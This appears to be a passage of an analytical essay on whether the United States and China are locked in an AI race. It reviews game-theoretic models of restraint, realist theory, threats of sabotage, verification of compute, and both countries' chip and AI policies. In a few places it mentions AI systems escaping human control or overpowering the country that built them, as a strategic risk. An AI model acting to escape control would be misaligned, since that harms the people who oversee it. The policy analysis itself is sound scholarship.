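Roussel and colleagues concluded that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a country's own interest, but what they call a pause is slower and perfectly safe development. A country that pauses in their model can still win. If both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without risk, and collects the full prize. The model's uncertainty parameter, σ, doesn't change this. They described it as covering doubts about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent.

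Under a real moratorium, a country that stops cannot win. As in the RAND model, joining a rival's race would then add no danger and might win the prize, so a country would always join, however large C is. Safe Harmony and Subversion would disappear, because each depends on a country preferring to pause while its rival races.

Joint restraint could still be stable. Let v be the value of a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, on the scale where a safe win is worth 1. A country that broke the moratorium and was sure to win would get 0.85 − 0.15C, so neither side would want to break it if C were greater than (0.85 − v)/0.15. C must exceed 2.3 if v is 0.5, and 5.7 if a world without superintelligence is worth no more than losing the race. The model therefore gives good support to the claim that countries might choose to develop AI more carefully out of self-interest. It supports only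 a weaker claim about a moratorium, that countries might keep one if they trusted each other.

Roussel and colleagues also argued that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cited open letters from researchers, polls in which most Americans wanted superintelligence held back until it was shown to be safe, and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023. This evidence shows that people worry about AI, but not whether a government's C is nearer 1 or 9, and the model gives opposite answers for those two values.

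A country also has more reason to race if it believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Tan called this extra reason a "saviour premium", and defined it as the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the two countries' chances of keeping AI under control. If a country thinks its own chance is 90 percent and its rival's is 80 percent, a disaster with a harm of 90 adds 9 to the value of going first. A worse disaster gives such a country a stronger reason to race, so the people most afraid of AI may race the hardest. Both countries can believe their own AI is safer, although at most one of them can be right.

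### When the choice comes round again

When two bakers face the same choice every Sunday, rather than just once, each can stay closed but threaten to open every Sunday from then on if the other ever opens. One day's extra trade may not be worth having to work every Sunday afterward. Game theorists have long known that such threats can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, provided that the players care enough about the future and don't know which round will be the last. If both bakers knew that the fiftieth Sunday was the last, neither would have a reason to stay closed that day. Neither would then have a reason to stay closed on the forty-ninth, and so on back to the first.

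An AI race differs from the bakers' problem because the arrival of AGI ends it. Abraham and colleagues therefore extended their RAND model to repeated rounds. In each round, the countries choose between careful and accelerated development, and there is a probability p that neither builds AGI. Until one does, both collect returns from ordinary AI, such as profits and better public services. When AGI arrives, they get the payoffs of the one-shot game.

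Take the earlier case where the shared cost of acceleration, c, was 1, making the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in each round without AGI, each country gets 1.2 if both are careful, each gets 1 if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone gets 1.5. If the countries fix their policies at the start and never react to each other, joint restraint fails at every value of p, because acceleration gives a higher payoff both before AGI arrives and when it does.

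The countries can now retaliate. Both begin carefully, but if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. The table below compares the total a country can expect if it keeps to restraint with the total it can expect if it accelerates in the first round.

| | Keep to restraint | Accelerate first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p = 0.9** | 16.8 | 14.6 | restraint |
| **p = 0.3** | 6.5 | 6.7 | acceleration |

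When p is 0.9, AGI takes ten rounds to arrive on average. A country that breaks the agreement gains a little in one round, then loses 0.2 in every later round before AGI, plus 1 from accelerated AGI. When p is 0.3, AGI takes fewer than one and a half rounds on average, so it will probably arrive before the rival of the first country to accelerate can respond, leaving that country's advantage intact. With these numbers, breaking the agreement becomes the better choice when p falls below about 0.42.

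Governments that believe AGI is imminent have more reason to race, because they expect to lose fewer years of shared benefits and a rival to have less time to retaliate. Two governments that both expect AGI within a year or two may be unable to keep an agreement that they would have kept if they had expected AGI in twenty years. This can happen even if the belief is false, because each government acts on its own forecast and its guess about the other's.

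One important exception is that people who think AGI is near may also think it is very dangerous. If c is 3 instead of 1, restraint is better than accelerating first at both values of p, because the one-shot game is already a stag hunt. A short timeline is most harmful when a government expects AI to advance quickly but doesn't think it is dangerous.

The second is that a long timeline helps only if joint restraint brings higher returns along the way than joint acceleration. Abraham and colleagues made this a condition of their result. If the interim returns are instead 1 for joint restraint and 1.2 for joint acceleration, restraint fails at a p of 0.9 as well as at 0.3. It isn't obvious which return is higher in practice. Careful development might avoid accidents and wasteful duplication, but faster development might bring better products and medicines sooner, and a country would want something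 in return for giving those up.

### How quickly a rival can respond

A round in the RAND model is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated, and to react. Suppose AGI has a 70 percent chance of arriving in any year. If the countries could check on each other only once a year, p would be 0.3 and restraint would fail. If they could check every three months, p would be about 0.74. With the interim returns cut to a quarter to match the shorter round, restraint would be worth 6.9 and accelerating first 6.2. Faster verification can therefore offset a short timeline, at least in its effect on the incentive to cheat.

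Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a similar conclusion with a model in which two companies can speed up or slow down at any moment. They thought the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety research. It could then strike at any time and would end both companies' profits. A disaster may become more likely the further ahead the AI gets.

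Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced, and that safety research advances half as fast as AI could. Slowing AI to the pace of safety research would limit growth to 5 percent. Both companies would prefer the slower pace if racing carried a constant risk of disaster of more than 5 percent a year. They would also need a reason to keep to it, and in this model they have one. A company that falls behind races until it catches up, so racing ahead brings no lasting lead if the rival sees it happen and follows at once.

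Fudenberg and Koh found that which outcomes are stable depends on the level of danger. Only racing is stable if the danger is low, both racing and pacing are stable if it is intermediate, and only pacing is stable if it is high. Patience and faster safety research both make pacing easier, but racing would remain a possible outcome even if safety research advanced almost as fast as AI. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a company that can keep new models to itself for a time, as AI companies do, can build up a lead before its rival knows to respond.

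The third range contrasts with Tan's model and the RAND model, where joint racing stays stable however great the danger. The results differ because of who controls the risk. In Tan's model, a country cannot reduce the danger by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the more advanced company, so a company that pauses leaves its rival alone in front, with a selfish reason to slow down. That is plausible if danger builds up gradually and the leader can see it coming. It is less plausible if the first sign of trouble is the disaster itself, or if the leader expects to win everything before a disaster happens.

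The same three ranges appear in a game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), if each player must be either always safe or always unsafe. Only unsafe play is stable when its risk of ruin is below about 52 percent, and only safe play is stable when that risk is above about 92 percent. The reason is simpler in this game. An unsafe player's disaster ruins only that player, so a safe player escapes it. A country might not escape if its rival lost control of a superintelligence.

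### Weapons, first strikes and risks that accumulate

Root was less hopeful about repeated play. Root started with a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, then added, one at a time, destabilising "wonder weapons" that breakthroughs on the way to AGI might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition made the competition worse.

This need not contradict the RAND result. The threat of retaliation deters a country only if its rival will still be able to carry it out. A breakthrough that let one side disarm the other would leave no next round in which to retaliate, and so would remove the threat that holds an agreement together. A country that feared such a breakthrough might also attack before it happened. Repeated play favours restraint when each round is a small step that the other side can answer, but may discourage it when any round could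 be decisive.

Root's last version included risks that accumulate: misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous AI to others. These risks could create conditions for cooperation. A 2 percent chance of disaster every year, for instance, adds up to about 18 percent over ten years. A government might therefore be less willing to race if it adds up the risks of all the years to come instead of comparing only this year's gain with this year's risk.

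The cooperation Root had in mind would support nonproliferation, with the two countries helping to keep dangerous AI out of other hands. They could do that and still race each other. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but kept building their own.

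## Does rivalry between states force a race whatever leaders want?

The games so far take each country's payoffs as given. Realists, who form one of the main schools in the study of international relations, think the payoffs come from the position states are in. States live in anarchy, which here means that no authority above them can enforce their promises or rescue them from attack. Realists think it matters little who governs in Washington or Beijing, because any leader there would feel the same pressure to race.

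John Mearsheimer, the best-known "offensive realist", draws the bleakest conclusion, that a state should take power whenever it can do so without too much harm to itself. He argues that great powers can all hurt one another, and none can be sure what another intends now or will intend under its next leader, so the safest position is to be much stronger than everyone else. On this view, a Chinese government that only wanted to be left alone would still have to fear an American lead in superintelligence. America might promise never to use it against China, but no one could force the next president to keep that promise.

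### The security dilemma

Other realists think most states want security more than dominance. These states can still end up in an arms race because of the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978) described in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*. Steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. The others respond, and every state may be less secure than before.

The security dilemma varies in strength, even though anarchy is constant. According to Jervis, states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm, when exploiting others would gain them little, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Cooperation is also easier when defending is easier than attacking, and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A town wall protects the people inside without threatening the next town, whereas a tank can be used to defend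 or attack.

AI does badly on the second of these tests, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's. Outsiders also can't count models the way they count missiles. It is less clear whether AI favours attack. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon guessed that better surveillance and targeting would help defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes other analysts' fears that AI will help attackers, for example by inventing new biological weapons.

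In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argued from the security dilemma that a quick race both sides could watch might be safer than a slow one they could not. She reasoned that states blunder into crises because they are unsure what their rivals can do, so the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, took the opposite view in the same collection, arguing that the Cold War rivals had years to work out doctrines and ways to talk in a crisis, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

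Kreps's argument depends on visibility as much as speed, but a race gives the leader a reason to hide its methods. Visibility may also increase the danger. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals who learn that they are closely matched may drop their precautions.

Neoliberals put more faith in international institutions than realists do. Jervis (1999) argues in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* that the two camps disagree less about how much conflict there is than about whether it is unnecessary, given that states want security. Conflict in an AI race would be unnecessary if both governments would accept an arrangement that left each of them safe, and if they could find a way to reach it.

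### What states learn to expect

Alexander Wendt argued in 1992 that anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, does not by itself make them rivals. States learn to see each other as friends or enemies from how each has behaved, and those views can change. Britain's nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, yet Americans never feared them as they feared Soviet ones. A British lead in AI would presumably worry Washington less than a Chinese lead, although neither Britain nor China answers to a higher authority.

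A realist can reply that Britain is too weak to challenge the United States, and that friendships end. But Wendt's point also applies to AI forecasting. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, noticed that many people predict dramatic technological change while assuming that hostility between Washington and Beijing will stay the same. That hostility could change, since both countries will eventually have new leaders.

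Mueller also cautioned against expecting too much from goodwill, because reputations change slowly and foreign governments pay most attention to whatever fits their existing suspicions. Although racing hard makes it difficult to reassure a rival, holding back may not reassure it much. Wendt's argument is therefore more useful to someone who expects AGI in twenty years than to someone who expects it in two.

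### Must states adopt what their rivals adopt?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and that societies have to adapt to it. Few scholars defend it in that form, but *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can adopt it without noticing.

A more plausible version attributes the pressure to competition. People are free to ignore a powerful tool, but armies and economies that do without it fall behind those that use it. After enough wars and bankruptcies, most of the societies that remain are ones that adopted the tool. Technology then seems to have driven history, even though people chose at every step whether to use it.

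Japan is a familiar example. Its rulers closed the country to most foreigners in the 1630s, and it stayed closed for more than two centuries. In 1853 an American squadron that included steam warships arrived to demand that Japan open, and Japan had no fleet that could resist it. Japan then adopted Western industry and weapons so quickly that it defeated China in the war of 1894–95.

Milner and Solstad argued in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology, because they don't want to be vulnerable to attack or coercion. But they also noted that states overwhelmingly rely on technology that someone else invented. Japan, for example, recovered without inventing the steamship or even getting it early.

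The argument from competition therefore suggests that no great power will go without advanced AI for long. It doesn't show that every great power must try to be first or cut corners on the way. That would follow only if coming second were disastrous, which requires the winner to gain enough power to stop anyone else from catching up.

### Do the reasons for racing also count against it?

Katzke and Futerman accepted that requirement for the sake of argument. They assumed that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, that states know this, and that states care most about their own survival. They reasoned that for the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve military power very suddenly, since otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of nuclear retaliation that keeps great powers from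 attacking each other.

These assumptions imply a risk of war. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a strong reason to attack the data centres and chip factories first. Katzke and Futerman considered three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and America would have no need to race either. America might try to keep the project secret, but it would be too big to hide. Or China might expect to win, but only if the race were close, and then neither side would have time to spare for safety. Better security against spies would protect the American lead by stopping China from stealing the model, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

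The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. An AI that could overpower every army in the world could also overpower the country that built it. And if AI improved suddenly enough to give one side a decisive advantage, engineers would have little time to replace methods of control that had stopped working.

Finally, a successful American project could destroy the democracy it was supposed to defend. The few people who controlled the AI would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Racing would add to this danger because the project would have to move quickly and in secret.

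How much of this holds depends on which assumption is wrong. If AI improves military power only gradually, no state needs to fear being disarmed overnight, which removes the case for an emergency race and much of the risk of war. But the leading state would still gain something, and the benefits of racing might not shrink as fast as the dangers. In the RAND model, a gain from speed of 1.6 and a shared cost of 3 produce a stag hunt. If the gain fell to 0.8 and the cost to 0.5, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which the race would be harder to avoid even though the stakes were lower.

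If states want dominance as well as survival, restraint becomes less attractive and promises become harder to believe. Katzke and Futerman pointed out that in a 2024 essay Amodei called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who read that would have reason to be suspicious even without Mearsheimer's theory. The risks of war and loss of control would remain, but a government that wanted dominance might accept them.

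Rendall and colleagues thought that policymakers were likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a war to prevent it less likely but also leads them to underestimate the risk of losing control of it. Their indifference might not last. The most dangerous case may be a government that starts to take superintelligence seriously just as its rival's project nears completion.

AI powerful enough to give a state a decisive advantage would not necessarily escape human control either. Losing control of it would be a catastrophe by definition, but how likely that is depends on how hard AI is to control. Advocates of racing argue that more capable AI helps with control, because researchers can study it and use it for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum replied that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI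 before a more powerful one replaces it. Safety tests are also of little use if nobody can stop development when a test goes badly.

The danger to democracy depends least on what rivals do. Advocates of racing can still answer that it is better for a few people in Washington to hold such power than a few people in Beijing. Perhaps so, but most Americans would then gain much less than the phrase "winning the race" suggests.

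### Would the winner dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive advantage may require a large gap in AI capability. If successive levels of capability were numbered, it might take level 30 against level 15, whereas many advocates of racing write as if, at some level, AI would defeat anyone one level behind. It is uncertain whether anyone could open up such a large gap, because the follower can copy or steal the leader's discoveries. The two report that in 2025 AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, on which only level 5 would stop the most determined spies of a powerful state.

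History offers some support for this scepticism. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) compared AI to steam engines, electricity and computers, which are useful almost everywhere. Such technologies can have profound military effects, but these depend on many further inventions and on armies changing how they work, so a country that invents one does not immediately gain a better army.

The best reply is that there could be an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes enormous. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody can dominate with an AI they don't control, and that they are most likely to lose control during an intelligence explosion. That risk makes a human victory less likely, but it doesn't make coming second any safer.

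In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon made the most detailed case against AI giving a state a decisive advantage. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. AI would remove this protection only if it made possible either a strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

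A state attempting a disarming strike would have to find its rival's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The rival could make it harder by using decoys and disconnecting its weapons from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. Fearon noted that countries fail to keep out drugs despite great efforts.

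Fearon compared great-power wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may outbid the stronger one. An AI that doubled a country's economy would make the country stronger, but not necessarily more willing to risk nuclear war.

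This is a strong argument against the idea that the winner could safely conquer everyone else, but it is weaker against less complete defeats. Fearon accepted that AI might help a state seize disputed territory, and discussed a Chinese attempt to knock out American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon offered no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security, and set aside powers such as mass mind control because almost no policy could guard against them. Rendall and colleagues objected that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

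Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not share his view. Mueller emphasised that deterrence depends on what decision-makers expect a technology to do. A government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has the same motive to race, or to attack, as one that is about to lose it. The structure of the international system may make states fearful, but they can't learn from it how powerful superintelligence will be.

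### Threatening sabotage instead of racing

In the earlier games, the only responses to a racing rival are to race or be left behind. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed stopping the rival's project instead. They called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum described it, each state would threaten to derail any attempt to build superintelligence, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Since every state would expect its project to fail, none would start one.

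The threat of sabotage lowers the expected payoff for racing alone. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 1, a country that races against a careful rival gets 6.6, compared with 6 if it also shows restraint. Suppose that successful sabotage would leave it with 5. Racing alone is then not worthwhile if the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 37.5 percent. A moderately good saboteur could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which joint restraint is stable.

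The rival also has to believe that the saboteur would carry out the attack. In the same example, a country whose rival races can get 5 points by racing too. Suppose that sabotage has an 80 percent chance of restoring joint restraint, worth 6, and otherwise leaves the country behind with 3.4. Sabotage is then worth about 5.5, half a point more than racing. If a war would lose the country 100 points, even a 1 percent chance of starting one would make sabotage a mistake. A government that expected to be dominated permanently would expect to gain much more from sabotage. If it valued stopping the rival at 20 points, an 80 percent chance of success would be worth about 16, and it could accept roughly a 15 percent chance of war.

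MAIM thus depends on states believing that AI could give one of them a decisive advantage, which is disputed, or on their having a comparable fear of losing control of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly objected that MAIM works only if the main powers already believe in it. A government that sees its new data centre as an ordinary investment, for example, will not expect anyone to bomb it.

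Critics also doubt that sabotage would stay mild. If AI made data centres very secure against hackers and spies, missiles would be the only way left to stop them. Rendall and colleagues found it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. But they thought either might go to war if it saw an intelligence explosion under way, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Relying on this threat would be dangerous, because a rival might not believe it until the last moment.

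Even successful sabotage might only delay a rival. Destroying a data centre leaves algorithmic advances intact, and developers will need fewer large sites as algorithms and chips improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless thought deterrence deserved further study, because a delay would give researchers and governments time to prepare and because racing also risks war.

MAIM also conflicts with a more cautious plan. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommended making America's AI industry more resilient and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or limiting the pace of development. A country that could survive a rival's lead would have less reason to panic. But resilient data centres are harder to sabotage, so the better America protected itself, the less China could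 rely on MAIM, which would recreate the security dilemma in a new form.

### Could anyone detect cheating?

The most practical objection to restraint is that a country could promise to stop and then carry on in secret. Verification has to catch a large violation early enough for other countries to respond, but it does not have to be perfect, as the trust thresholds in the earlier games showed.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating often expose military secrets too. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe placed AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so inspectors would have to examine them closely, and AI is so widespread that they would see secrets wherever they inspected.

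Katzke and Futerman agreed about AI in general but thought that superintelligence was an exception. A project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and a country could keep its military systems elsewhere. But companies use similar data centres to train ordinary commercial models, so an inspector who finds a huge training run may be unable to tell whether it is meant to produce a better office assistant or a superintelligence. A treaty could avoid this problem by limiting every run above a certain size, but that would also hold back profitable products.

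Brundage's proposals in the collection start with the chips. Advanced AI chips come from a few firms, including Nvidia, which designs them, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them. Each chip can do a limited number of calculations a second. If inspectors know how many chips a country has and can account for how most are used, they can estimate how much "dark compute" is left over for cheating.

Suppose that a forbidden training run would take 100,000 chips 90 days, and that inspectors can account for all but 5,000 of a country's chips. The run would take about five years on those 5,000 chips, or about six months if better algorithms made training ten times as efficient. An agreement that was safe when the two sides signed it could therefore become unsafe even if neither side hid any more chips.

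The methods differ in how ready they are:

| What inspectors would check | Readiness | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| **Data centres**, through satellite images and power use | Usable now for large sites | What the computers are doing, and for whom |
| **Chips**, through sales records and inventories | Rough national estimates exist; a full count would need cooperation | Smuggled chips and computers rented abroad |
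| **Training runs**, through outside auditors | In development; auditors need access that rivals may refuse | Runs that nobody declares |
| **Training runs**, through hardware that reports how chips are used | Mostly research and early designs | Older chips without the hardware, and tampering |

Satellites and estimates of computing power can already show roughly who is able to train a large model. Writing in 2025, Brundage doubted that external signals would ever show whether a data centre was doing authorised work. Checking this would take auditors or special hardware, which were then the least developed methods. Brundage also warned that past arms-control agreements had needed years of research and negotiation. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still considered it an open question whether states could verify limits on superintelligence and would accept the monitoring.

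Evasion has already begun under the much looser rules of American export controls. Brundage cited a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese AI companies had flown suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around chip restrictions. A register of chips inside China would not cover computing done abroad unless the countries hosting the data centres joined the agreement.

Even a complete count of chips and large training runs would miss some progress. Researchers could look for better algorithms in small experiments, and AI systems that a treaty allowed could help them. Rendall and colleagues expected that better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors would then have to monitor far more than a few giant data centers.

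Verification is therefore more promising for a pause of a few years than for a permanent ban. During such a pause, the largest projects would probably still need conspicuous data centres, and neither country would have to trust the other's word about them. Inspectors could not prevent a country from secretly inventing a better algorithm, but they could make it difficult to use one at scale unnoticed.

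## What are the United States and China in fact pursuing?

Most of the arguments so far assume that the United States and China both want to build the most powerful AI first. Their plans, spending and trade policies, which are a better guide to their aims than speeches about winning, only partly support that assumption.

### America's plan

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". According to Transformer, the plan is to achieve this dominance by getting as much of the world as possible to use American technology. The administration proposed to cut regulation, speed up the building of data centres, discourage US states from passing AI laws and buy more AI for the government, especially the military.

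Some of this is racing in the strict sense of giving up safety for fear of a rival. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, said that R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But Trump had promised the revocation during his campaign, so R1 cannot have been the reason for it, though rivalry with China gave him a good argument for it.

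Most of the money for AI in the United States comes from companies. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Transformer that American firms were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to create AGI. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, up from about $800 million in 2021. The US government has cleared the way for companies that are trying to build AGI, but it therefore has no AGI project of its own on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

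The Trump administration's vocabulary can obscure what the United States is pursuing. Trump has called all AI "super intelligence", or SI, since September 2026, and his officials have adopted the term. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) applies it to chips and servers that are already on sale. An American official who talks about a dialogue on super intelligence may therefore mean AI in general.

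### Would a country that feared subjugation sell the chips?

The United States still bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. Almost a year later Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He credited Trump with taking a "very firm line".

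In April 2026 Bessent had said that losing at AI would be "game over". The two positions are hard to reconcile. Suppose the American government would pay $10 trillion to avoid losing, about four months of the country's output and a low price for avoiding subjugation. If selling H200s made a Chinese victory one percentage point more likely, the sales would do $100 billion of expected harm. With a quarter share of the revenue, the government would earn that much only if Nvidia sold China $400 billion worth of chips.

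Sacks answered that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own. If that is right, the sales might make a Chinese victory less likely. But while keeping China dependent on Nvidia might help the United States in the 2030s, it would be no help in a race that somebody wins in 2027. Anyone who sells chips for this reason doesn't expect the race to end soon.

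It is also possible that nobody in Washington weighed the sales against the danger of losing. Nvidia wanted the business, Anthropic wanted tighter controls, and Bessent had spoken of differences over chips between the Treasury and the Commerce Department, though he later played them down. Bargaining like this can produce an inconsistent policy even if everyone involved is sincere.

In November 2026 the Trump administration tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' access to American chips. These companies could not import the chips but had been able to rent them in other countries' data centres. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, sold them computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of also diverting chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies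 must now identify who is using their computers. Sellers also need extra licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

Selling the second-best chips while making it harder to rent the best ones makes much more sense for a government that wants to stay ahead and make money than for one that thinks coming second would end American independence. The White House may yet come to believe that, but it had not acted on such a belief by the end of 2026.

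### China's plans

The most comprehensive statement of Chinese AI policy is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, which according to Transformer mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The initiative is modelled on Internet+, a 2015 programme to bring the internet into every industry. The most urgent aims of AI+ are to strengthen the economy and deal with the country's demographic problems. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

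China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions AGI. The government promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a cautious phrase that commits it to very little. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a planner who uses it may mean a tool that works in many industries rather than a machine that could do most people's jobs.

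These documents are weaker evidence that China isn't trying to build AGI than critics of the race narrative sometimes suggest. A government with a secret AGI project would be unlikely to mention it in an industrial plan. The American plan is also full of adoption targets, so the same reasoning would imply that the United States isn't trying to build AGI either.

China's use of its computing power is more telling. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of advanced chips working together, and China has far fewer of these chips than the United States. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably gather them for one or two huge projects, but Beijing had made no concerted effort to do so when the publication Transformer examined its policy in the spring of 2026. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that the Communist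 Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but Chinese scientists disagree about how to do it. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that making language models larger will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

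Their view complicates the usual reading of Chinese policy. If AGI needs a body, putting AI into robots and factories is a way of working towards it. Zhu might see the factory robots Beijing subsidises as the most direct route to AGI, while an American might conclude from the same subsidies that China has no interest in it.

### How far behind is China?

Comparable figures for the two countries' AI spending are scarce. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have been counting only government money, because the figures for companies suggest that American ones spend more. The Chinese start-up Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This comparison probably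 exaggerates the gap, since a larger Chinese company like Alibaba can pay for research out of its shopping and cloud businesses. Even so, no Chinese company is known to spend as much as the largest American ones.

The gap between the models is much smaller. On 3 December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. Asia Society gave a similar figure, two or three months, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. But the gap depends on the task. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, and in October the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

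In chips, by contrast, Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind", though he had an interest in saying so because he was defending the sales. Even if he was right, a country can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models, because following takes fewer resources than leading. Chinese developers can read American research, study how American models behave, and skip the experiments that failed. They have also had to learn to do more with less computing power.

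A follower that relies on the leader's discoveries may never overtake it, so a three-month gap does not mean that China is three months from winning. Such comparisons also leave out models that American companies have built but not released. The small gap does suggest that coming second is not so bad. The China analyst Dan Wang made this point in a letter at the end of 2025, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* He thought that Chinese companies would probably follow closely if American ones achieved superintelligence, so an American monopoly would likely last only if the advantage was immediately decisive.

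### Different contests, or one race with fewer chips?

On one reading of this evidence, the two countries are competing for different things. Chan said that Chinese developers were "racing along other axes of progress", meaning efficiency, adoption and AI in physical machines. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) compared the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. Rapley also described Beijing as willing to slow things down at home. It has pressed employers to limit job losses from AI and set up a formal system of AI regulation, whereas the Trump administration has mostly reacted to problems as they came up.

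The other reading is that China would like to race but can't. Any sensible developer without enough advanced chips would work on efficiency and sell useful products while it waited for more. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly said that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer chips and less money but also strong industries that produce plenty of data. Chan himself attributed the Chinese approach partly to "industry constraints", so it might change if those constraints disappeared.

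As long as chips are scarce, China will behave in much the same way whether or not it wants AGI. Finding out whether it does requires looking at situations where wanting AGI would change its behavior.

| Situation | If China is in a different contest | If China is racing with fewer chips |
|---|---|---|
| **America offers to sell better chips** | Buys few, to protect its own chip industry | Buys all it can |
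| **The government allocates scarce computing power** | Spreads it across industries | Concentrates it in a few very large training runs |
| **Safety or employment rules slow companies down** | Keeps the rules | Exempts its leading AI developers |
| **Chinese factories make many more advanced chips** | Uses most of them to run AI products | Uses most of them to train larger models |

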